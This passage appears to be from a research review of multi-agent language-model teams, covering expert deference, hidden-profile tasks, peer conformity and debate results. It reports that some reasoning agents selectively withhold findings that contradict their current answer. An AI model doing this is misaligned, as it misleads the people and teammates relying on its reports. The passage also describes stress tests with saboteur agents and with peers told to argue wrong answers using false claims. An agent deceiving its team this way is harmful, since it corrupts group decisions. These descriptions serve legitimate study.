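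Averaging should also protect a team from a bad member. If a saboteur took the expert's place in a team of four and ranked the heating unit first, the team's average would put it fourth, only one place from where the others ranked it. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team do badly, while the other agents had no special information. The teams' results on the two survival tasks hardly got worse. The researchers suggest a trade-off in which the tendency that wastes an expert's knowledge also limits the damage from a saboteur.

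The trade-off is plausible, but the experiment had only three runs per condition, and its result has another possible explanation. Models can recognise a terrible survival ranking, so the other agents may have rejected the saboteur's ideas without averaging them in. They also had no reason to treat the saboteur as an expert. Telling the team that the saboteur is the expert would be a harder test, and would show whether a team that defers more is also easier to mislead.

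Agents sometimes follow a lone dissenter instead of diluting its view. Ko and colleagues describe a case in which an agent running on Qwen2.5 7B sided with one adversary, running on the larger Qwen2.5 14B, against four peers that had the right answer.

### The benchmark results

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of four different models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. These teams included some models stronger than those in the ranking tasks. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the members were GPT-5 (29% correct when working alone), Claude Opus 4 (15%), o4-mini (14%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (12.5%).

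Here the expert can change with every question. It is an agent that answered that question correctly or, if none did, the model with the best overall score. An ideal selector, which always picks a correct member when there is one, would score 47.5% on Humanity's Last Exam. The team scored 28.0%, so the relative synergy gap is

(47.5 − 28.0) ÷ 47.5 = 41.1%

This is the largest of the five gaps, and the smallest is 6.3%. The paper's conclusion says that teams fall short by these amounts "even when told who the expert is", but the figures come from teams that were not told. When the team was told who the expert was, it scored 36% on the exam and the gap was 24.2%. The table gives all the scores, in percent.

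| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Ideal selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge) | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

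An unaided team can't be expected to match the ideal selector, which has access to the answer key. The selector also gets credit for lucky guesses. If four agents guess independently on a question with four options, there is a 68% chance that at least one is right, but the group couldn't tell which one.

The teams' shortfall is much smaller when measured against the best single model. On Humanity's Last Exam, it shrinks from 41.1% to (29 − 28) ÷ 29, or 3.4%. On four of the five benchmarks, the team scored within two points of its best member, a difference too small to mean much with 100 questions. The teams didn't gain from working together, and were clearly worse than their best member only on mathematics.

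Discussion also brought the teams closer to their best member. On Humanity's Last Exam, a majority vote without discussion scored 14%, half of what the team scored after talking, so the weaker models must often have adopted the right answer from a stronger one. Compromise can't explain these results as it explains the rankings, because two different answers to a question usually have no middle ground. The researchers analyzed conversations only from the ranking tasks.

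Naming the expert raised the score on four of the five benchmarks, and on those four the team beat its best single model. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, naming the expert closed more than half the gap to the ideal selector. By the researchers' way of dividing the shortfall, identifying the expert was therefore the larger problem on these three benchmarks, unlike on the ranking tasks.

But the message naming the expert drew on the answer key. The optimised prompt for short factual questions even included the statement that the expert's first answer "is known to be correct". A team that always copied the named agent would have matched the ideal selector, scoring 47.5% on Humanity's Last Exam instead of the 36% the team got. This is the best evidence from the benchmarks that agents don't make full use of an expert they know about.

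The result doesn't depend on one form of discussion. Pappu and colleagues also tried a simultaneous debate and a version in which agents could decline to speak. Without a named expert, teams in these two versions scored between four points below and two points above the best single model, and no version matched the ideal selector's score.

### Later evidence

Pappu and colleagues suspect that models compromise because developers train them to be helpful and agreeable, but they didn't compare these models with versions without this training.

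Newer models still accommodate others under pressure. In one set of tasks from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), an agent must divide resources with a teammate to maximize their combined score. The teammate follows a script, and a program checks the result. In one task, two groups of campers share food, water and firewood. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best possible split, worth 39 points, but accepted one worth 37 when its teammate threatened to walk away.

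Five leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, always found the best split when they worked alone and knew both sides' needs. They accepted a worse offer in 6% of runs with an ordinary teammate, and in 81% when the teammate pushed, appealed to guilt and threatened to leave. Agents usually knew there was a problem, and across all 19 models tested, they had objected at least once in 86% of the runs in which they gave in. More reasoning didn't help, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave in more often with high reasoning effort (96%) than with the default setting (90%).

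In these tasks, as in the Moon discussions, an agent with a better answer gives it up to reach agreement. But no agent is named as an expert, and giving way in a negotiation has a benefit, since the alternative may be no deal. Even under pressure, the leading models' agreements kept 95% of the best possible joint score. Wu and colleagues therefore show that current models are accommodating, but not that this makes a team lose much of its expertise.

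Agents also respond to information about who is reliable. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) varied how it described the source of a message to three small open models. A stated track record shifted the models' preferences between answers more than professional status did. The message in the Moon task had already described the expert by its performance, so a lack of such information can't explain the failure there. The two results could both hold if knowing who is reliable moves agents only part of the way towards the expert.

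How a team organises itself greatly affects its performance. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared eight protocols over 25,000 tasks, using groups of 4 to 256 agents. The best protocol fixed the speaking order but let agents choose their own roles, and it outperformed central control by 14% and full autonomy by 44%. These figures compare protocols with one another, not with the best member, so they aren't evidence of strong synergy.

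*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026), a later paper led by Pappu, describes teams that learn from earlier collaborations how to assign roles, divide a discussion into phases, and decide who speaks and who sees what. On five mathematics and physics benchmarks, the teams averaged 66.7%, compared with 48.8% for their strongest member. Giving that member as much computation as the team raised its score only to 58.7%. Always picking the best of the members' independent answers would have scored 59.0%, so the teams must have solved some problems that no member had solved alone.

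The gain was larger on tasks with higher demonstrability, psychologists' term for how well a team can tell correct reasoning from incorrect once someone has presented it. Across eight benchmarks, the rank correlation between demonstrability and the team's advantage over its strongest member was 0.90. Eight benchmarks are few, but the pattern fits older research on human teams. Agents that can check a proof don't need to know who the expert is, but if they can't judge the case for moving a heating unit, they have to decide whom to trust.

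## Why do groups overlook facts that only one agent holds?

In a hidden profile, the answer depends on facts spread across the whole group, so there may be no expert to follow. Each agent has to contribute what it alone knows, and agents often fail to. Li and colleagues measured this with HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, and found that groups usually choose a wrong option even though together they hold all the facts they need.

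### An evacuation with four missing facts

In one task, four agents must decide whether to evacuate to West City, East Town or North Hill. All of them know the same seven facts:

- West City lies across a bridge over the river. Its hotels are ready with supplies.
- East Town lies through a tunnel. It offers shelter and volunteers.
- North Hill has a driveway and walking trails, but a mudslide blocks the trails. Its school is usable but lacks privacy.

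North Hill looks like the worst choice. But each agent also has one fact of its own.

| Agent | What only this agent knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

The first two facts together mean the bridge is about to flood, and the other two mean fire has cut off the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which the agents can still reach by the driveway.

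This case is harder than the museum example, where the agent that knew about the closed bridge could rule out Tuesday by itself. Here, agent 3 knows only where a truck was going, and agent 4 knows about a fire but not where it is. Neither has much reason to think its fact matters until the other speaks.

### How large the shortfall is

The researchers wrote three of the tasks themselves and adapted five from studies of people. For the rest, they had GPT-4.1 write 200 candidates and tested each one on GPT-4.1 agents that answered without discussion. They kept the 57 on which these agents were right at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts and at most 20% of the time when the facts were divided.

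Li and colleagues then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. After discussion, agents with divided information chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the information did so 80.7% of the time. Discussion helped, since no model's agents had averaged more than 21.7% beforehand, but agents choosing at random among three options would have scored 33%.

People have the same difficulty. Li and colleagues gave the three hand-written tasks to 96 people, who chatted in groups of four for 15 minutes. The table compares their percentage of correct answers with GPT-4.1's on the same tasks.

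| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at using a complete set of facts, but worse at pooling scattered facts through discussion. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap to full-information performance for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. These percentages are rough because there were only 24 human groups and three tasks.

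### How a fact stays hidden

Groups overlook these facts partly because the agent holding one doesn't know that the others lack it. The HiddenBench prompt lists the agent's facts in random order, without indicating which ones the others have. It also calls for replies of one or two sentences, so an agent in the evacuation task has to choose which of eight facts to mention.

Shared facts have an advantage even if the agents choose which facts to mention at random. Suppose each agent mentions one of its eight facts per round. All four agents hold each shared fact, so the probability that someone mentions a given one in the first round is 41%, compared with 12.5% for a fact that only one agent holds. After five rounds, the probabilities are 93% and 49%, and the chance that all four unique facts have come up is only 6%. Real agents may do worse, because an agent that favours East Town has a reason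 to mention the shelter and the volunteers again.

The repeated facts all point the same way, so the agents soon agree. Li and colleagues quote an agent from a weaker group that wrote "I agree—let's choose East Town" before the hidden facts came up. Once they agree, none of them asks what might be missing. Agents in the best groups, such as those running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, more often said that a point was new to them and asked for more facts.

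*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another HiddenBench discussion that went wrong. Four agents running on Qwen3-8B had to choose a warehouse for relief supplies after a storm. One agent never mentioned that the backup generator at Central Depot was destroyed, and another never mentioned that Hilltop Storage was the only site with a full staff. The group rejected Central Depot because its foundations had flooded, but unanimously chose Bayview Warehouse instead of Hilltop. One agent had known from the start that Bayview had lost half its roof and couldn't keep supplies dry. Agents can therefore fail to use a decisive fact as well as fail to share it.

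Stasser and Titus's explanation, that people tend to discuss what several of them already know, fits these discussions better than groupthink does. The discussions do meet the definition of groupthink, because the agents agree early and don't mention contrary information. But Schlesinger knowingly kept quiet about his doubts over the Bay of Pigs, while the agent that knows about the truck may have no doubts to suppress.

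### Selective sharing

Some agents seem to hold back facts that count against their own answer. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tested nine models on a hiring task in which the better candidate is the one with more positive findings. The five agents in a group all read a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. An ordinary agent also has one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so it sees four for the weaker and three for the stronger. If five such agents pool everything, they have eight findings for the weaker candidate and eleven for the stronger.

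In each of three rounds, an agent published its recommendation and could reveal one private finding. Models that reason before answering tended to reveal findings that supported their current choice and withhold findings that supported the correct one. This selective sharing is closer to groupthink than overlooking a truck is, because the agents chose what to reveal and had been instructed to count every finding.

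It doesn't follow that the agents were hiding disagreement. Mansuri and colleagues also asked each agent for a private answer, and in one experiment on four models they published these answers in place of the public ones. This improved the results of discussion only for GPT-4o-mini, an older model. In the three newer models, private and public answers already matched, so there was little hidden dissent to reveal. An agent can thus withhold a contrary fact without privately holding a contrary opinion. (Agents that do disagree may still yield to a visible majority, which is a separate problem.)

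### What helps a group find the facts

Li and colleagues tested several changes with GPT-4.1 on their three hand-written tasks, where groups normally scored 23.3%. Longer discussions did not reliably help. Accuracy rose from 10.8% with 5 rounds to 23.3% with 15, then fell to 13.3% with 20. The researchers suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the margins of error are wide enough that the fall could be chance.

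Asking the agents to be cooperative or to reason step by step made almost no difference. Telling them that others might have different information raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything they knew raised it to 46.7%. Part of the problem is therefore that agents don't know when a fact is unique to them, but even agents told to share everything don't do so reliably.

Larger groups benefited less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three, 25.0 in groups of four and only 0.6 in groups of seven. This is plausible because larger groups have more unique facts to collect, but the trend isn't smooth. Some of the difference may also come from the tasks, because the researchers had to write new ones for groups of five or more and had only five for each of these sizes.

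Telling one agent in a group to be adversarial had opposite effects on different models. It raised the accuracy of groups of four GPT-4.1 agents from 23.3% to 49.2%, but reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 88.9% to 30.6%. An adversarial agent can disrupt an early consensus, but it can also disrupt a group that was already sharing its facts well.

The clearest evidence about where groups fail comes from two further experiments on 18 tasks. In one, the program made every agent disclose all its information in the first round. In the other, an extra "secretary" agent summarised what the others had disclosed. The table shows the percentage accuracy in each experiment and for a simple protocol that the researchers tested on the same tasks.

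| Model | Ordinary discussion | Secretary | Exchange, then decide | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7 | 24.1 | 80.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 98.2 |

Once all the facts had been shared, the agents nearly always found the answer, so groups fail mainly because some facts go unshared. Summaries helped Gemini much more than GPT-4.1, which suggests that models also differ in how well they use facts already mentioned.

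Full disclosure works here because each agent has only a few facts. An agent that has read a thousand documents can't paste them all into a discussion, so the simple protocol is more practical. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The agents never learn that their information differs.

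A third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rose from 4.3% to 74.3% with this protocol. The size of these gains is uncertain because the starting scores are unusually low. On all 65 tasks, Flash-Lite scored 39.4% and Flash 55.0% with ordinary discussion. Scores with the protocol are still higher than these, but by much less.

### Consilience: choosing who speaks and why

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, go further with a program that decides, after every message, what the group should do next and who should speak. Each agent first reports how likely it thinks each answer is. From these reports and the transcript, the program estimates the group's uncertainty and disagreement, how much the last message repeated, how much new evidence it added, and how long the discussion has become. It also calculates a score for premature consensus:

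average probability of the leading answer × (1 − new evidence in the last message)

The score counts only in the early rounds, when the leading answer has a probability above 70% and the new-evidence rating is below 0.3. If the agents are 90% sure of East Town and the last message has a new-evidence rating of 0.1, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81.

The program then chooses one of four requests. It can ask the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's to challenge the leading answer or explain a disagreement, or it can ask the agent that has spoken least for a new fact or a short statement of evidence. In the evacuation task, such a request might prompt agent 3 to mention the truck while the others are still praising East Town.

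The version that chooses requests by fixed rules averaged 83% on HiddenBench across 12 models, compared with 26% for discussion in a fixed speaking order. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 100%. The 83% average is higher than the 70% that agents scored when given all the facts. This is possible because those agents answered without discussion, and a model can overlook or misread facts in a long list.

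But it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from choosing requests well. The Consilience prompt marks which information only that agent can see and instructs it to share relevant evidence. That removes much of the difficulty in Li and colleagues' tasks, where agents don't know which of their facts are unique. When Babu and colleagues removed the four requests one at a time, average accuracy fell by at most 4.6 points. A discussion in a fixed order, with the same labels on private facts, would be a better comparison.

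Consilience also has a statistical safeguard. Before acting on a request, the program tries out the alternatives and replaces the request if its result is too far below the best one. The threshold is set from earlier discussions. Babu and colleagues prove that, if the new discussion resembles those, the program's first choice in any given round will meet the threshold with at least a chosen probability. This guarantee applies to the program's own measure of a good discussion, not to whether the group gets the right answer. The safeguard requires several trial messages for each one the group uses, yet the rule-based version averaged 82% on the same 12 models without it.

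### Training agents to share

Chen and colleagues tried to train the model itself to share information that other agents lack. They used a game in which each agent sees part of a table of ratings and the group must find the option with the highest total. An agent earned a reward when its message made the correct option more probable for its listeners. For example, a message that raises this probability from 1/4 to 1/2 earns one bit for each listener, or two bits if there are two listeners. Repeating a rating that everyone already has earns no reward.

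The training also raised scores on HiddenBench, where groups running on Qwen3-8B improved from 64.2% to 75.0%. Agents in these groups disclosed 74.3% of their private facts, up from 68.5%. This measure is crude because it counts a fact as disclosed if enough of its words appear in a message. Before training, groups running on the smaller Qwen3-4B scored about as well as those running on Qwen3-8B, though by this measure their agents disclosed only 24.5% of their private facts.

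Chen and colleagues' score before training is higher than the 14.9% that Babu and colleagues report for the same Qwen3-8B model in their fixed-order discussion. Chen and colleagues let agents reason at length before their final answers, which may account for some of the difference. A HiddenBench score depends on both the model and the protocol, so scores from different papers can't be used to rank models.

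### Does greater capability solve the problem?

Anthropic ran a hidden-profile test on Claude models in August 2026. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 runs per model. A run succeeded if most of the group voted for the better option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85% of the time, while groups using the other models succeeded between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time.

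Most of these models did worse than the 50% expected by chance because the shared facts misled them. Anthropic reports that agents either never volunteered their own facts or didn't press them once a consensus had formed. It also warns that making agents more willing to believe a lone dissenter would make them easier to deceive.

Anthropic concludes that performance on this test rises with a model's intelligence. Li and colleagues conclude that neither a model's size nor its individual accuracy reliably predicts how well its groups do. On HiddenBench, versions of GPT-5 did not substantially outperform the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, and discussion did not improve GPT-5 Nano's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.1%, the best result of the 15 models, but its agents scored 98.1% when they had all the facts.

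The two findings are compatible if capability helps but isn't sufficient. Babu and colleagues' results for the Qwen3 family, tested with one protocol, fit this view. Accuracy in fixed-order discussion rose from 9% for the version with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 29% for the one with 235 billion. Accuracy for a model working alone with all the facts rose more, from 27% to 86%, so the gap between individual and group accuracy grew.

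The Mythos 5 results show that a current model can largely overcome the problem without a special protocol. But Mythos 5 is the only model so far ahead of the rest, so it is unclear whether general capability or some change in its training made the difference. Its groups still failed in about 15% of runs, on decisions that a fully informed agent almost never gets wrong.

Mansuri and colleagues found that more reasoning can make discussion less useful. In all six models where they turned reasoning off or down to the lowest available setting, groups gained more from discussion. GPT-4o-mini also gained more than the newer reasoning models because its agents revealed more of the decisive evidence, although they made poorer use of it. The test format probably exaggerates this effect. Agents could reveal only one finding per round and couldn't argue in their own words, so selective sharing hurt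 the group. In an open discussion, a capable agent could list everything it knows in its first message.

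## Why do agents give up correct answers when peers disagree?

An agent that answers correctly by itself often switches to a wrong answer after reading that its peers chose it, so a group can lose a correct answer that one of its members already had. Researchers can easily produce this in small models, and at least one reasoning model does it too. It is harder to judge how much this harms ordinary discussions, because many tests use peers that are wrong on purpose.

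An agent knows little about its peers. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates, agents saw their peers' answers, shortened reasoning and stated confidence. The prompt included a warning that peers "may be wrong", but no information about how often each peer had been right before or whether nine matching answers had been reached independently.

### When agreement is evidence

Changing an answer because others disagree can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose an agent is 70% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Three peers say no, and each peer is right 60% of the time on such questions. If the peers' errors are independent, the odds in favour of yes become

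(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6)³ ≈ 0.69

This is a probability of about 41%, so the agent should switch to no.

If the three peers always make the same mistakes, they count as one peer, and the agent should be 61% sure of yes and keep its answer. If the peers are no better than a coin toss, their agreement is not evidence, and the agent should stay at 70%. Copies of one model are often closer to the second case than the first. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) makes a similar point about people who consult several AI agents. Anyone can set up many agents on the same data, so the number that agree may be unrelated to accuracy.

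An agent that yields to wrong peers may therefore be using a sensible rule in a situation where it fails.

### One agent against five peers

Ko and colleagues had five peers advise a representative agent and varied four features of the peers, one at a time. To vary the number of opponents, they told zero to five peers to defend the same wrong answer, using false claims if necessary. The other peers tried to answer correctly.

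The table shows the percentage of correct answers on questions about race and ethnicity from BBQ, a test of social bias. In this part of the test, a short passage contains the information needed to answer.

| Representative agent | 0 opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91 | 86 | 83 | 76 | 68 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99 | 98 | 96 | 77 | 46 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 99 | 98 | 79 | 60 | 52 |
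| o4-mini | 99 | 99 | 99 | 88 | 83 | 72 |

Most of these agents coped well with one or two opponents but did much worse once opponents were the majority. The reasoning model, o4-mini, held out best but still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong when all five peers opposed it.

Each added opponent replaced a peer that was usually right, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more opposition from that of less support. In Asch's experiments, a single ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). Gemma 3 12B still got more than half its answers wrong when one peer was not an opponent.

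The instructions probably account for some of the effect. Ko and colleagues told the representative agent to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and, in some versions of the prompt, to synthesise their collective input. An agent that adopts the majority answer is arguably following these instructions. When the researchers asked the agent to explain one such choice, it cited the majority of the responses. A useful comparison would be to instruct the agent to solve the problem itself and treat its peers' responses as optional advice.

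Ko and colleagues varied the opponents' apparent expertise by changing the model they ran on, without telling the representative agent. On MMLU-Pro, a representative agent running on Qwen2.5 7B scored 29.9% against three opponents on the same model and 22.6% against three on the larger Qwen2.5 14B. An agent running on the 14B model scored 31.3% against three 14B opponents and 37.4% against three 7B opponents. The researchers call this perceived expertise, but larger models may also write better arguments. Similarity in style may matter too, since the 7B agent scored 25.2% against GPT-4o opponents, a smaller drop than against Qwen2.5 14B opponents.

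The third feature was the length of the argument, which Ko and colleagues used to test the dominant speaker effect. They varied a single opponent's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. On BBQ, the longest arguments lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B by 3 to 4 percentage points. Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points when the passage contained the answer, but very little when it didn't and the right response was to say so. In one conversation, the 14B model sided with a five-sentence argument over peers who had each given one correct sentence, and it repeated the argument's wording.

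Longer arguments usually contain more reasons, so an agent might be persuaded by those reasons and not by length itself. Padding a short argument with sentences that add no reasons would separate the two effects, but Ko and colleagues didn't try this.

Finally, the researchers told three opponents to stress their credibility, present logical evidence or appeal to emotion. None of these styles made opponents reliably more persuasive against Qwen2.5 7B, and some made them slightly less so. Against Qwen2.5 14B, appeals to credibility and logic made opponents more persuasive in every subject area of MMLU-Pro. All three styles lowered its accuracy by up to 7 points on BBQ questions that gave too little information to answer, but had no effect when the passage contained the answer. Rhetoric seems to matter more when an agent has nothing concrete to check it against, whereas the effect of length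 showed the opposite pattern.

### One strong model against two weaker ones

An agent that argues better can have more influence than a larger group. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) had agents debate topics such as universal basic income. After each of three turns, a neutral GPT-4o agent chose the most persuasive debater.

When one larger model argued for a position and two smaller ones argued against it, the neutral agent sided with the larger model in 66% of turns. When they swapped sides, it did so in 58%. Averaging the two figures to account for the neutral agent's own leanings on the topics gives 62%. The same average against a single smaller model was 67%, so adding a second opponent made only a small difference.

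Being in the majority still helped when the debaters were equally capable, with two larger models beating a single larger model in about 62% of turns. But these questions have no right answer, and the neutral agent's task was to pick the most persuasive side. The results therefore show that argument quality can compensate for being outnumbered, but not that agents give up answers they know.

### Pressure without arguments

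*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested peer influence without arguments. A model first answered a multiple-choice question alone, then answered again after seeing six invented peers make statements such as "I go with (B)". Because the peers gave no reasons, any influence they had must have come from their answers, which makes this close to a pure test of conformity.

In the mixed condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six gave the right answer or all six gave the same wrong one. The table shows the percentage of initially right answers that the model gave up and the percentage of initially wrong answers that it corrected.

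| Model | Lost, mixed peers | Lost, all peers wrong | Corrected, mixed peers | Corrected, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 95.5 | 55.6 | 98.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7 | 61.3 | 24.4 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5 | 18.4 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8 | 79.6 | 44.0 | 59.0 |
| All four | 15.6 | 62.9 | 32.7 | 51.5 |

Compared with mixed peers, unanimously wrong peers increased losses by 47 points, while unanimously right peers increased corrections by 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. The comparison with mixed peers exaggerates this difference, though, because the right answer already has the most support in that condition, so moving to six wrong peers changes the balance of opinion much more than moving to six right ones. The questions a model first got wrong are also probably harder, as Qu and colleagues point out.

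A fairer comparison uses only the unanimous conditions, where the models gave up 62.9% of their right answers and corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones. This smaller difference doesn't hold for every model. Qwen2.5 7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong, while Gemma 2 9B rarely followed them.

Claimed authority had a smaller effect than agreement. Giving one of the mixed peers a label such as "team leader" raised the share of right answers lost from 15.6% to 20.6%. When Qu and colleagues increased the number of labelled peers from one to five, models moved to the labelled side about 30 points more often when that side was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong. But every extra label also added a peer to that side, so much of this increase may come from the number of peers.

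Unanimous peers can also make errors more alike. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, models that had started with a different wrong answer often switched to it. Models that were initially wrong ended up with the peers' wrong answer in 56.8% of cases. A later vote would count these answers as additional support for it.

### Asch's test with models

In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Alessandro Bellina, Giordano De Marzo and David Garcia tested whether models yield even on easy questions, using visual tasks as simple as Asch's. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that the models always answered correctly when alone but began to choose the wrong line when told that a group of other participants had chosen it. The group's size and unanimity affected how often they did this. The models also followed "scientists"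 and "judges" more than "kids" or "chatbots".

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found nearly the opposite. In its version of Asch's test, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120B almost never followed a unanimous wrong majority. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B began to conform while the Llama models still almost never did, which suggests that gpt-oss-120B was reproducing a result described in its training data.

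The disagreement is hard to resolve because the two studies used different prompts and tasks, but it shows that yielding on an easy question isn't a fixed property of language models. A model that conforms in a famous experiment may also be reproducing the known result, so tests with unfamiliar questions are more informative.

### Right answers lost in debate

In real debates, unlike these tests, peers are not instructed to be wrong and can respond to one another. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran two-round debates among three agents, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in ten combinations. They compared a majority vote after the debate with a vote on the agents' first answers.

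Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons. Accuracy fell for all ten teams on common-sense questions, seven on general knowledge and four on school mathematics. Many of the changes were only one or two points and could be chance, but some were large. A team of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28% on general knowledge, while a team with one agent on each model rose from 57.8% to 63.4%.

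Most agents that started with a wrong answer never corrected it, and agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when neither of the others shared it. Wynn and colleagues take this as evidence of social influence. It fits that explanation, but an agent is also more likely to be the only one with the right answer when the question is difficult, and it may understand such questions less well.

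Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments have better controls. In one control, which they call self-correction, ten agents reconsidered their own answers for the same number of rounds without input from peers. In another, the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. GSM-Hard contains school math problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains difficult questions in subjects such as physics and accounting. The table gives percentages.

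| Benchmark and model | Right answers lost in debate | Wrong answers corrected in debate | Team accuracy, debate | Team accuracy, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 6.9 | 18.8 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 70.0 | 10.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.9 | 8.0 | 39.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 12.9 | 18.9 | 60.7 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 14.8 | 17.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 |
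| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4 | 15.8 | 45.0 | 47.7 |

The first two columns can't be compared directly, because one is a share of right answers and the other is a share of wrong ones. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B corrected 18.9% of wrong answers and lost 12.9% of right ones. If 60 of 100 answers are right before debate, each of those changes affects about eight answers, so they roughly cancel out. At these rates, debate stops improving accuracy at roughly 60%, which is close to the team's actual score.

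Debate did worse than self-correction in every row, although the differences for Llama 3.1 8B were not statistically significant. Over three runs on GSM-Hard, the Ministral teams solved 100 of 300 problems only with self-correction and 17 only with debate. In 56 of those 100, most of the agents had the right answer before they saw their peers' answers. For Qwen2.5 7B, the corresponding figures were about 171 and 104 out of 3,051.

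Most of Ministral's losses on GSM-Hard seem to have come from extra text disrupting the agents' arithmetic rather than from conformity. The agents matched the most common answer among their peers only 26.5% of the time, and they agreed with one another less after debate than after self-correction. Reading reasoning about unrelated problems also lowered the team's accuracy, to 31.3%.

Bertalanič and Fortuna's strongest evidence of "groupthink" is that agents matched their peers' most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. But this figure seems to include agents that already held that answer. On MMLU-Hard, agents matched the answers to unrelated problems about 25% of the time, which is the rate chance would produce with four options.

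In a further test on GSM-Hard, agents using the larger Qwen2.5 32B matched the most common answer 95.4% of the time but lost none of their right answers. Debate still scored lower than self-correction, at 58.6% against 63.0%. At least one agent had the right answer at the end of 59.9% of debates, compared with 70.0% of self-correction runs. Agents that settled on a shared answer apparently stopped finding better ones, so agreement can hurt a group's results even when no agent gives up a correct answer.

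### Three proposed causes

Many researchers blame training on human ratings, which may make models agreeable towards other agents as well as users. Wynn and colleagues tested a remedy by telling agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers. This didn't significantly reduce the loss of correct answers, and in many cases increased it. The result doesn't test the training explanation, since a tendency acquired in training could survive a change of prompt.

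*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained to follow instructions conformed less than models without this training. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory, that such training makes models more agreeable and so more likely to conform. However, instruction training has several parts, and one might make models more agreeable while another makes them better at answering. A proper test would compare otherwise identical models with and without training on human ratings.

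A second possible cause, which experimenters have tested more directly, is that models rely heavily on whatever text is in their context. Besides the test in which unrelated reasoning changed Ministral's answers, Qu and colleagues ran a control in which all six peers said they were unsure. Models still changed 25.3% of their answers, and Llama 3.1 8B changed 44.0%. Some revision therefore comes from being asked again with more text in the context, rather than from disagreement.

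An agent's own written reasoning can also make it less likely to change its answer. When Qu and colleagues told models to reason step by step, the models lost 36.5% of their right answers to unanimously wrong peers, instead of 63.9%. But they also accepted fewer corrections. Qu and colleagues suggest that a model leans on its earlier reasoning because it is still in the context. Deleting the reasoning before showing the peers' answers could test this. Asking models to reflect after seeing their peers' answers had a similar drawback. It cut losses to 41.2%, but it also cut corrections from 52.7% to 33.4% when peers were unanimously right.

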